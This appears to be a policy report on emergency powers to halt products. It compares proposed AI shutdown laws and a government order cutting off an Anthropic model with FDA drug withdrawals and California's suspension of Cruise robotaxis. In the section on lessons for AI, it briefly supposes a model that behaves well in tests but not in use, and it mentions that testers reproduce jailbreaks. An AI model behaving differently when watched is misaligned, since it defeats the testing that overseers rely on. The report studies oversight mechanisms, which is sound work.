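The AI Kill Switch Act's wide range of measures is useful if officials choose the narrowest one that works, but it also lets a careless or hostile official shut off more than necessary. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about when a stop is justified because it sets a numerical threshold for catastrophe, whereas the Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control category could cover trivial mishaps.

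Klaassen and Frazier's questions are just as hard to answer under current law. Officials had no published standard for sending the June letter.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fear of political misuse rests largely on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The government had used the company's models in classified systems for years, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes a critic who describes this as a power reserved for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The critic saw the threat as a message to every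 American company to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

Courts have disagreed about two supply chain risk designations that the government made against Anthropic under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

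The California ruling is the best evidence that officials might use a security power to punish a company for its views. The appeals ruling suggests either that courts will not always stop them or, if the majority was right, that the Pentagon had a legitimate concern. Anthropic lost government business because of the designation, but its models stayed available to the public. A hostile official with a general stop power could do far more damage by cutting off public access as well.

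The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their models, but the Pentagon can treat that kind of control as a danger under another law.

It is harder to show that politics explains the June export order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out one AI company for arbitrary, heavy-handed treatment, but the government restricted OpenAI's models too, two weeks after stopping Anthropic's. It made a request to OpenAI before launch but threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties after launch. That difference could reflect favouritism, or it could reflect that Fable was already in public use and, by officials' account, Anthropic had refused to cooperate. Published criteria would have made it much easier to tell which explanation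 was right.

### Dependent users and untested claims

A mistaken stop can do harm even when it is made in good faith. Organisations that had built their work around Fable 5 lost access to it with "no warning and no recourse", as Chamberlain Hrdlicka puts it. They were unlikely to get compensation from Anthropic, whose standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the resulting losses. NEPIC, a British industry group that quotes those terms, warns that hosting a model in the UK does not protect customers from a shutdown.

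The order was intended to prevent cyberattacks, but it also hurt cyber defenders, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. In the longer term, customers may turn to other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* notes that strict US controls have had this effect before, on products including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Buyers may accept inferior technology if they can rely on getting it.

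The warning in June came from Amazon, and Anthropic disputed its seriousness. An article in War on the Rocks argues that even if the government was right about the danger, it took one technology company's word over another's because it had no trusted process for testing the claim. Kessler insists that the government makes its own assessments, but the government has not published the one behind the order. The R Street Institute asks whether officials can now stop a model whenever anyone reports a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so a competitor that wanted to trigger a stop could usually find one to report.

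An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a more technical objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that attackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism. It compares the mechanism to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. But the flaw found a year later let users block the government's access and still use the encryption. It did not let attackers in, so the comparison gives the objection little support. The objection is also weak for hosted models, which their developers can already switch off. It would be stronger for AI agents on customers' own machines if each had to obey a remote shutdown signal.

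### Whether declining to legislate removes the danger

The government cut off Fable's users and blacklisted Anthropic without any new AI law. If Congress does nothing, officials will keep those powers, with no published test for using them against a model and no deadline for a restart. Chamberlain Hrdlicka expects officials to use export controls this way again because the June order worked immediately. Frazier opposes arbitrary power but concludes that Congress should pass a framework for governing AI. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and Rozenshtein notes that he also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

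Opponents of a new law can still fairly reply that the weak legal basis of the June order restrained officials, because they risked losing in court. A clear statute would remove much of that risk for unjustified orders as well as justified ones. For instance, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would let an official acting on an untested claim keep a model offline for more than twice as long as the June shutdown, and courts could consider only constitutional objections.

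A new law would reduce the danger only if it also limited the older powers. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not limit export powers. Congress could improve either bill by letting a judge see the evidence, in private if necessary, within a few days of an order. It could also require CAISI to try to reproduce a reported flaw while a provisional order is in force. These changes would guard against false alarms better than against bad faith, since an official determined to punish a company could still cite some other ground, such as a suspicious foreign customer.

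Any such law would also need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a veto could produce sensible, light-touch rules, because the administration says it wants to regulate AI lightly. But a bill that limited the existing powers would take away discretion that the President's own officials used in June. They would keep that discretion if he vetoed the bill and Congress could not override him.

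## Does an agency reverse its own approval in time? The record of US drug withdrawals

A single agency that both approved and suspended AI systems would have to decide whether to stop something it had already approved. The FDA has faced that decision with drugs for decades and has often taken years to act. It is less clear whether officials were defending their approvals or the law made them wait. Giving the two powers to separate agencies would help if officials were defending their approvals, but it would do little about delays caused by the law.

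### Who can take a drug off the market

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval without proving that the drug is dangerous. Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, it can do so if new evidence leaves the drug's safety or effectiveness unproven, or if the company's application contained an untrue statement of material fact. Officials can therefore end an approval without admitting that they were wrong to grant it.

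The drug stays on sale while the company uses its right to a hearing, unless the health secretary suspends the approval for an imminent hazard. The statute forbids the secretary to delegate that decision, so the FDA commissioner can recommend a suspension but can't order one. After a suspension, the company gets an expedited hearing, according to the eCFR. The suspension also covers generic copies under the eCFR's *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application*.

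The FDA has even less power over drugs that have already left the factory. It confirmed to Brennan (2017), in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA’s Arsenal*, that it could not order a drug recall. The month before, it had approached the maker of Hyland's teething tablets about recalling them because they contained inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a plant extract linked to more than 400 reports of harm in children. The company did not agree until that April.

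Congress made an exception in 2018 for controlled substances such as opioids. The U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* lets officials order companies to stop distributing one immediately. Officials can then hold an informal hearing within ten days and order a recall, unless the recall would endanger health more than leaving the product in use. Biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies have their own rules, including a power to suspend the licence, as the consultancy PROMETRIKA notes.

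| Product | Fastest compulsory stop | Who can order it | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most drugs | Suspension for imminent hazard | The health secretary personally | Voluntary, unless a court steps in |
| Controlled substances | Order to cease distribution | The director of the FDA's drug centre, or someone more senior | Compulsory after a hearing |
| Biological products | Suspension of the licence | The FDA | Compulsory for hazardous batches |
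| Medical devices | Order to cease distribution | The FDA | Compulsory after a hearing |

In 2025 and 2026, Congress does not seem to have given the FDA a general power to recall drugs. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, still describes ordinary drug recalls as requests that the agency can enforce only through legal action. As a result, the director of the drug centre can halt distribution of an opioid, but only a Cabinet member can stop distribution of a diabetes pill as quickly.

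### The phenformin suspension of 1977

A Cabinet member once stopped the sale of a diabetes pill, phenformin. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. It was still on sale six months later, and on 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, to suspend it.

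Califano asked the FDA for its view. Its Bureau of Drugs began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May, with hearings due to start in October. The FDA also held a public hearing on the petition, and its Commissioner sent Califano analyses in June and July. Califano suspended the drug on 25 July, 94 days after the petition, and gave companies up to 90 more days to end general sales so that patients could change treatment.

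The Bureau of Drugs estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. At that rate, between 12 and 185 people died while officials considered the petition. Califano's order was still much faster than the ordinary withdrawal, which the FDA did not complete until November 1978, about 18 months after the bureau proposed it.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug available. In *Forsham v. Califano*, Judge Corcoran (1977) refused to block the suspension. His *Memorandum and Order* rejected the argument that an imminent hazard has to be a crisis. It was enough that serious harm was likely before the normal process could finish. He also let Califano phase the drug out and keep it available to the few patients who needed it, reasoning that the power to suspend implied the power to do so in an orderly way.

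The plaintiffs argued that other drugs might be just as hazardous, but Corcoran held that Califano could reasonably act on phenformin first. That ruling counts against critics who say the Commerce Department should have sent letters to other AI developers when it sent one to Anthropic, though Lutnick, unlike Califano, had not published his reasons.

Phenformin was the first drug suspended under this power and appears to remain the only one. In the 1980s Secretary Margaret Heckler declined to suspend two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, and asked for new labels instead. The FDA's best estimate was that two blood disorders caused by the drugs killed 16 people per million users. The Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she compared this with 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin. Using the only suspension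 as the benchmark made it easier to refuse one for any less lethal drug.

Letting only the Secretary suspend a drug makes one person clearly accountable, but it also exposes the power to political pressure. In *FDA admits in abortion pill lawsuit that HHS can suspend any drug*, an article for the anti-abortion group Live Action, Novielli points to this power as a way to halt mifepristone. A Secretary who used it against that drug would struggle to convince opponents that the decision rested on evidence alone.

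### Vioxx and David Graham's testimony

The charge that approvers defend their own decisions comes mostly from the case of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients recorded roughly four times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on an older painkiller, naproxen. The FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until April 2002. Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

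Seven weeks later David Graham, who worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified to the Senate Finance Committee. He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He blamed the agency's structure. His office studied drugs already on the market, but the Office of New Drugs, which had approved them, decided whether to act. Graham said its staff almost always responded to a serious warning by denying it, because they had approved the drug. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in that office, defended the FDA's handling of Vioxx at the same hearing.

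The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, partly supported Graham in 2006. It reported that the FDA had no clear process for making decisions about drugs already on sale and that the safety office's role in those decisions was poorly defined.

In 2005 Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate centre within the FDA that would report directly to the Commissioner and could act against drugs on the market. The Institute of Medicine, in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), instead favoured giving the safety office and the approving office joint authority over safety actions after approval. As the theory of parallel decisions shows, if both offices have to agree, a reluctant approving office can still block action against a drug. Congress adopted neither proposal in its 2007 reform, but gave the FDA powers to require new studies, order label changes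 and restrict how companies distribute a risky drug.

Graham's testimony offers a rough test of what an independent office might have done. He named five other drugs that he thought needed urgent scrutiny. Two of them, Bextra and Meridia, were withdrawn by their makers at the FDA's request, in 2005 and 2010. The other three were Accutane, whose generic versions are still on sale, the widely prescribed cholesterol drug Crestor, and the asthma drug Serevent. Graham did not ask for all five to be banned, but an office that shared his suspicions and could act on them might have taken Bextra and Meridia off the market sooner and wrongly removed one or two of the others.

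The evidence was also less clear at the time than it looks now. Naproxen might have been protecting people from heart attacks, which would have made Vioxx look worse by comparison, and no major foreign regulator had pulled Vioxx either. In February 2005, after Merck's withdrawal, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. They also voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale. Less than two months later the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it anyway, so in that case the agency was more willing than its outside advisers to reverse its approval.

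Research confirms that drug withdrawals are slow but does not establish why. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined 462 medicines that regulators or companies around the world had withdrawn because of adverse reactions. The median gap between the first reports of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. The gap could come from officials defending their own approvals or from rare side effects that take years to distinguish from chance.

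Withdrawals for safety or effectiveness are also fairly uncommon. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, cites an estimate that the FDA has withdrawn approval of around 600 applications for these reasons in its history. That could mean the agency approves few bad drugs or that it removes few of them. Nearly every regulator withdraws only what it approved, so researchers have no good comparison group of agencies that rule on drugs they did not approve.

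### Where the twelve years went with Makena

Individual cases are more informative because their dates show who caused the delay. Makena was an injection intended to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on promising early evidence if it then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In that trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% of those on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

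| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2011 | |
| Results of the confirmatory trial | March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | October 2020 | 1 year 7 months |
| Public hearing | October 2022 | 2 years |
| FDA withdraws approval | April 2023 | 6 months |

Two-thirds of the time between Makena's approval and its withdrawal passed before anyone had the trial results. Approval made the trial harder to run because American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited mostly abroad. Such delays persist. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval were behind schedule or overdue.

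Reluctance could explain some of the nineteen months between the results and the proposal, though outside advisers were themselves split, favouring withdrawal by only nine votes to seven. It can't explain the thirty months after that. By then the drug centre was arguing publicly against its own approval, and the company was using its right to contest the case. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, the FDA took more than four times as long to withdraw Makena as the 207 days it had spent reviewing it. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the agency had already reviewed an earlier, unsuccessful application.)

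At the end of 2022, Congress created a faster withdrawal procedure for drugs with accelerated approval. The ordinary procedure still applies to all other drugs, and in 2026 the FDA had to use it against Tavneos, a treatment for a rare disease that inflames small blood vessels.

The agency had approved Tavneos in October 2021, although its reviewers disagreed about whether it should (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Review Team Split On Amgen's Tavneos Years Before Withdrawal Request*). More than three years later, the drug centre learned that people running the main trial had manipulated its results (FDA, 2026, *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*). The company had not disclosed the original analysis, which had not shown that the drug worked. The centre was also increasingly worried about liver injuries, some fatal.

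The FDA first asked Amgen, which now owns Tavneos, to withdraw the drug voluntarily. Fierce Pharma's *Amgen resists FDA request to pull rare disease drug Tavneos* dates the request to 16 January 2026 and the refusal to 28 January. On 27 April, the FDA's drug centre sent Amgen a *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026). *Amgen Seeks FDA Hearing, Files New Data to Prevent Tavneos Market Withdrawal* (Farhat, 2026) reports that the company filed its case for a hearing on 23 July, with more than 70 studies covering over 2,200 patients. Tavneos was still on sale more than six months after the first request.

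The Commissioner decides whether to grant a hearing and then whether to withdraw the drug. This means the staff who proposed the withdrawal don't make the final decision, but it also makes the case depend on a post with high turnover. Marty Makary, the Commissioner at the time of the proposal, resigned in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner was next in line (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

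### The same drug in Europe

European regulators had also approved Tavneos based on the manipulated trial, so they too had a decision to defend, but they reversed it much faster. EMA's *Tavneos* (2026), a case page from the European Medicines Agency, dates the start of the review to 29 January. On 25 June the agency's medicines committee recommended ending the authorisation, and the European Commission made that binding across the EU on 4 August, 187 days after the review began. In the same period the FDA got no further than receiving Amgen's case for a hearing.

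The comparison suggests that procedure matters more than an agency's reluctance to admit a mistake, at least where the agency can say that the company misled it. In Europe the committee considers the company's evidence during a single review, whereas in the United States the company can demand a hearing after the drug centre completes its analysis. The European decision could turn out to be a mistake. Amgen relies heavily on data from ordinary medical practice, which the European committee considered and found insufficient.

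EU law also has a faster procedure for urgent safety problems, which a national authority or the Commission can start when it is considering a suspension. The EMA's safety committee then has 60 days to make a recommendation. If patients need protection sooner, a national authority may suspend the medicine in its own country, provided it tells the Commission, the EMA and the other countries by the next working day. That suspension lasts until there is a common decision, which binds everyone.

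France tested this arrangement in 2013. In January, its regulator announced that it would suspend Diane 35, an acne drug that many women took as a contraceptive, after linking it to four deaths from blood clots over 25 years. The European review concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for certain women with acne or excess hair, as long as doctors followed new precautions. France had to lift the suspension, and the drug returned in January 2014. France had been able to act on its own fears without deciding for other countries, but French patients lost the drug for months.

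### Patients who lose a treatment

Officials may also hesitate because some patients are better off with a risky drug than without it. Amgen (2026) argues that Tavneos is one of very few options for people with severe disease and lets them take fewer steroids, which also have serious side effects. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point holds for many drugs.

Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, is the clearest example. Its maker withdrew it in November 2000, nine months after approval, because some patients had developed severe bowel complications and several had died. The withdrawal was probably right for most users but wrong for some, and other patients campaigned to get the drug back. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it to return for a much smaller group of women with severe symptoms, and restricted who could prescribe it.

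### Elevidys and the power of a request

When the FDA wants to stop a drug quickly, it usually asks the company to act voluntarily. BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos* describes such a request as the typical first step, with court orders to follow if the company refuses. The July 2025 dispute over Elevidys shows how much a request can achieve and how quickly officials can change their minds about one.

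Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. By that summer two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and a third patient had died in a trial of a related therapy from the same company, Sarepta. On Friday 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, arguing that it saw no new danger for patients who could still walk, and the FDA announced the refusal the same day. By Monday the company had agreed, and it paused shipments on Tuesday evening.

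Sarepta explained that it needed a productive relationship with the FDA. It had other therapies awaiting decisions, and hospitals were already pausing treatment. Because Elevidys is a biological product, the FDA could also have moved to suspend its licence without going to the health secretary. Amgen refused a similar request six months later and kept selling Tavneos. Amgen was much larger than Sarepta, the main dispute was over whether the drug worked, and the FDA could not quickly order a halt itself. A request seems to work best when the company believes an order will follow.

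The restart was less orderly. On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming shipments for boys who could walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. Families and political allies of the President had also been pressing for the drug's return. Because the pause was formally Sarepta's own decision, the FDA did not have to publish criteria for ending it, and outsiders could not easily tell how much the recommendation rested on the evidence. In November the agency added its strongest type of warning and limited the approval to patients who can walk.

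This episode gives Graham some support. Peter Marks, the official who had overruled FDA reviewers to approve Elevidys and then to widen its use, had left the agency that spring. The new head of the centre, Vinay Prasad, had publicly criticised those approvals and had no reason to defend them. The FDA held the powers to approve and to stop the drug throughout, but different people were now using them. A change of staff may provide some of the benefit that reformers expect from a separate agency, though nobody can arrange for one to happen when a danger appears.

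### From medicines to AI models

Congress could allow an AI system to be halted before a hearing, as happened with the drug phenformin. In the Makena and Tavneos cases, officials already wanted to reverse their own approvals, so a second agency bound by the same hearing rules would have waited just as long. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would avoid that delay. The Act's main weakness is that a developer could wait up to 30 days after requesting a hearing, compared with ten days after the order for a controlled substance.

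The bar on delegating the suspension power is a poor model for AI. Califano took three months to act on a danger that FDA advisers had already recognised, and no Secretary seems to have used the power since. A better rule would follow the 2018 law on controlled substances and let a designated senior official sign a short emergency order, leaving longer ones to the Secretary.

An AI agency would share only some of the FDA's trouble gathering evidence. Heart attacks are common, so no single case could prove that Vioxx had caused one. Testers can often reproduce a jailbreak within hours, so an AI agency would have less excuse for a two-year delay. Other dangers would be harder to detect, such as a model that behaves well in tests but not in use, or one that gives slightly harmful advice to millions of people. To find those, the agency would need something like the FDA's system for monitoring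 drugs in use. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that manufacturers have to report adverse events, and that doctors and the public can report them too.

AI can also cause harm much faster. Phenformin killed people at a fairly steady monthly rate, so Califano could estimate how many would die if he waited. A model that helps someone attack a power grid might do no damage for months and then an enormous amount in a day. Officials would have no death rate to work from, and would have to act on their judgement of what people could do with the model.

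Stopping a hosted model is easier than recalling a drug. StatPearls cites a study in which the FDA failed to use its alert systems for a fifth of the most serious recalls, whereas a developer can cut off every user from one place. The developer can often move users to an older model, while many patients with a rare disease have no alternative drug. It may also be able to fix the problem, which is not possible with a drug's molecule. Anthropic, for example, had a new classifier ready within 18 days. Most AI stops should therefore end in a restart, and drug law offers little guidance on restarts because it mostly deals with ending approvals permanently.

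If Congress creates an approval system, it should be careful with deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before a statutory deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Rushed approvals would give an AI agency more decisions to reverse.

It would also be useful for AI rules to follow drug law's treatment of generic copies, since a copy carries the same danger as the original. In June 2026, such a rule would have required officials either to restrict the eight other models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration or to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous.

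## Does a second regulator speed up a stop? California's robotaxis

California divides control of robotaxis between two state agencies. Each approves one aspect of the service and can suspend what it approved. In October 2023 both acted against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, 22 days after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

That was much faster than the FDA's withdrawal of Makena or Secretary Califano's suspension of phenformin. We can't know how quickly a single regulator would have acted, but the dates when each agency learned about the dragging give some idea of whether the second one helped.

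### Who controls a robotaxi

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car can safely drive itself. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, the stage at which a company can charge for rides. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, investigates defects and can order recalls. Cities have almost no power over the service.

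| Body | Approval | Stop power | Restart decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Driverless testing and deployment | Suspends or withdraws its permits; since 2026, can also restrict where, when and how many cars drive | The DMV, once the company has corrected the problem |
| CPUC | Carrying passengers | Suspends or withdraws the passenger permit | The CPUC, for its own permit |
| NHTSA | None | Orders recalls | The company, after making the repair |
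| Cities | None | Since 2026, can clear cars out of an emergency zone | The city, when the emergency ends |

A robotaxi company needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC, and the second approval can take a long time. The DMV cleared Waymo to expand into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The CPUC approved the matching passenger safety plan almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo accounts for part of that gap, because its plan dates from January.

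### The August 2023 expansion

The two agencies had already taken different approaches before the Cruise crash. In early August 2023 the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Local officials had been complaining since January about driverless cars that stopped in traffic, sometimes for hours.

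Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. About a week after the vote, Cruise halved its fleet of 300. CalMatters' *Two state agencies ground Cruise driverless cars for public safety* (2023) reports that the DMV ordered the cut. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, calls the cut voluntary, because the DMV's only formal options at the time were to suspend or withdraw a permit. Like Sarepta, Cruise had reason to expect an order if it refused.

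This is good evidence for having a second agency. The CPUC had just expanded the service, and the DMV cut it back without waiting for the CPUC to reverse its decision. The city had no such success. Its attorney asked the CPUC to put the expansion on hold and planned to seek a rehearing, but the rehearing application was still pending when the DMV suspended Cruise in late October.

### What happened on 2 October

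At about 9:30 pm a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran into her and stopped. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Most of what is known about the company's response comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The investigators collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the document review was also unfinished and that some employees were unavailable for interview.

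By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including people who would brief officials that day. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. None of them raised the dragging unprompted in any briefing.

| Agency | What it learned on 3 October | When it received the full video | What it did |
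|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 pm | Opened an investigation on 16 October |
| DMV | It saw a video, but the two sides dispute how much of it | 13 October | Suspended Cruise on 24 October |
| CPUC | A Cruise employee described the crash by phone and left out the dragging | 19 October | Suspended Cruise on 24 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | They watched the full video, noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it | Saw it at a meeting on 3 October | Had no power to stop the service |

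California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) maintains that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told CalMatters that it had shown the complete video several times. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle whether it had. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have hidden the ending.

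The firm found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. But some employees recalled hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting had been relieved that officials missed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Even if the video problem was an accident, at least some people at Cruise seem to have known that the DMV had missed something important.

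### Where the 22 days went

The DMV asked Cruise for the full footage on 10 October, eight days after the crash. It received the footage three days later and suspended the company eleven days after that. Missing evidence can therefore explain at most half of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. If Cruise had handed over the video on 3 October and the DMV had still needed eleven days to decide, it would have acted on 14 October.

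About 150 Cruise robotaxis were in San Francisco at the time, and the software fault had not been fixed. The risk on any given day was probably small. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. But the DMV could not have known that the risk was small until it had examined the fault.

The DMV had issued Cruise's deployment permit, so it was also reversing its own approval. Relations had been friendly, and the DMV's director was already scheduled to visit Cruise's offices the morning after the crash to discuss a larger fleet. By 16 October, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol were accusing the company of misleading them. A Cruise executive wrote that one highway patrol official felt "punked" but had assured her he was still the company's advocate.

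The DMV could act faster than the FDA partly because it did not have to hold a hearing first. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on its deployment permit, and the DMV then had up to 21 days to hold it, but the suspension took effect immediately and stayed in force. Like the European regulators who withdrew Tavneos, the DMV could also argue that the company had given it bad information. It suspended the permit because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

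### Whether one suspension was enough

The DMV's suspension ended Cruise's driverless taxi service in California without requiring the CPUC's agreement. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that under the commission's rules, a company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses the authority to carry passengers in driverless cars.

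A CPUC spokesperson told CalMatters that the two agencies had decided separately. That may be true, but the DMV's decision alone would have ended the driverless service. The CPUC added one restriction by also barring Cruise from carrying passengers in cars with a safety driver, which the DMV still allowed it to test.

The CPUC's power to stop a robotaxi company is narrower than the DMV's. If the CPUC had acted alone, Cruise could presumably have kept testing empty driverless cars under its DMV permits. Empty cars were also dangerous in this case, because the person at risk was in the street. An agency that can stop only one use of a product may leave the main danger in place.

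Neither state agency had authority outside California, but Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other market too. It told NHTSA on 27 October that it wanted to rebuild public trust. On 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 of its driving systems. The remedy was new software that would have kept the car still after the October collision.

### Whether more agencies meant more information

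The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, which its spokesperson identified as NHTSA. Otherwise, the DMV might have continued to believe that the car had stopped and stayed where it was. The difference between what NHTSA had and what the DMV remembered seeing also gave the DMV its evidence of misrepresentation. A company has a harder time leaving something out when several agencies share information.

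But the help came from the federal agency rather than the second state regulator, the CPUC. The CPUC asked Cruise for footage on 5 October, five days before the DMV did, but gave the company 14 days to respond. The DMV gave Cruise one day and had the video within three. On 11 October CPUC staff met the DMV and learned that it was trying to get a longer video. They still waited for Cruise's reply, which arrived on 19 October, six days after the DMV got its copy.

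NHTSA did better because it asked for a copy of the video as soon as its meeting ended, and Cruise sent it less than three hours later. Any of the other agencies could have asked for a copy too. Because the city's officials had watched the full video several times, they understood the crash better than anyone else in government that afternoon. But the DMV says it heard about the dragging only from NHTSA.

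A gap in the DMV's formal reporting rules carried over to the CPUC's. The CPUC required companies to send it every report that the DMV required, so that both agencies would have the same information. But the DMV required written collision reports only for cars operating under a testing permit. The car in this crash was operating under a deployment permit, and Cruise concluded that it did not have to file one.

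NHTSA's rules required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's first two reports omitted the dragging. A paralegal prepared both, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the second before filing. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, at General Motors' urging. By then the reports were of little use for deciding whether to stop the service.

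### Whether either agency waited

The CPUC's behaviour is consistent with the concern that each agency will leave the work to the other. It knew by 11 October that the DMV was seeking the footage, kept its own later deadline, and announced its suspension only after the DMV had acted. It had little reason to go first, because a DMV suspension would end the driverless service automatically.

The CPUC may also have simply needed more time. It received the full video on a Thursday, and the DMV acted the following Tuesday. Three working days is not long to prepare a suspension, and the CPUC had opened its own inquiry within three days of the crash. The evidence shows that the CPUC was slow, but doesn't establish that the DMV was the reason.

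The DMV does not seem to have waited for anyone. It suspended Cruise eight days after NHTSA opened its investigation, long before NHTSA could have finished. This makes sense because officials are more likely to wait when responsibility is unclear, and the DMV was plainly responsible for whether the cars were safe to drive.

The DMV had taken enforcement action against a robotaxi company only once before, and that case, involving Pony.ai, is a rough comparison. The DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider in October 2021. A report quoted in the State Assembly's briefing describes the DMV's response as swift. The CPUC had little to do with the case because these were test cars. The DMV was therefore able to act quickly without needing a second state agency, although the case was also easier because there was no misleading video.

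### What Cruise had to do to restart

The DMV sent Cruise a list of questions with its order. The company had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and describe how it had revised its procedures and training for incidents involving pedestrians. It also had to explain why it had not shared complete footage at first and what it would do differently, and to hand over everything it had given NHTSA.

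This gave Cruise far more guidance than Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic, although the DMV set no deadline for its own decision and defined no test. A software update could fix the car's response to a collision, but it could not show that Cruise would be candid after the next crash.

The CPUC could also have kept the service closed. It noted in its December ruling that it could suspend or withdraw the passenger permit on its own, even if the DMV ended its suspension. Cruise therefore needed both agencies to allow a restart, although one had been enough to stop it.

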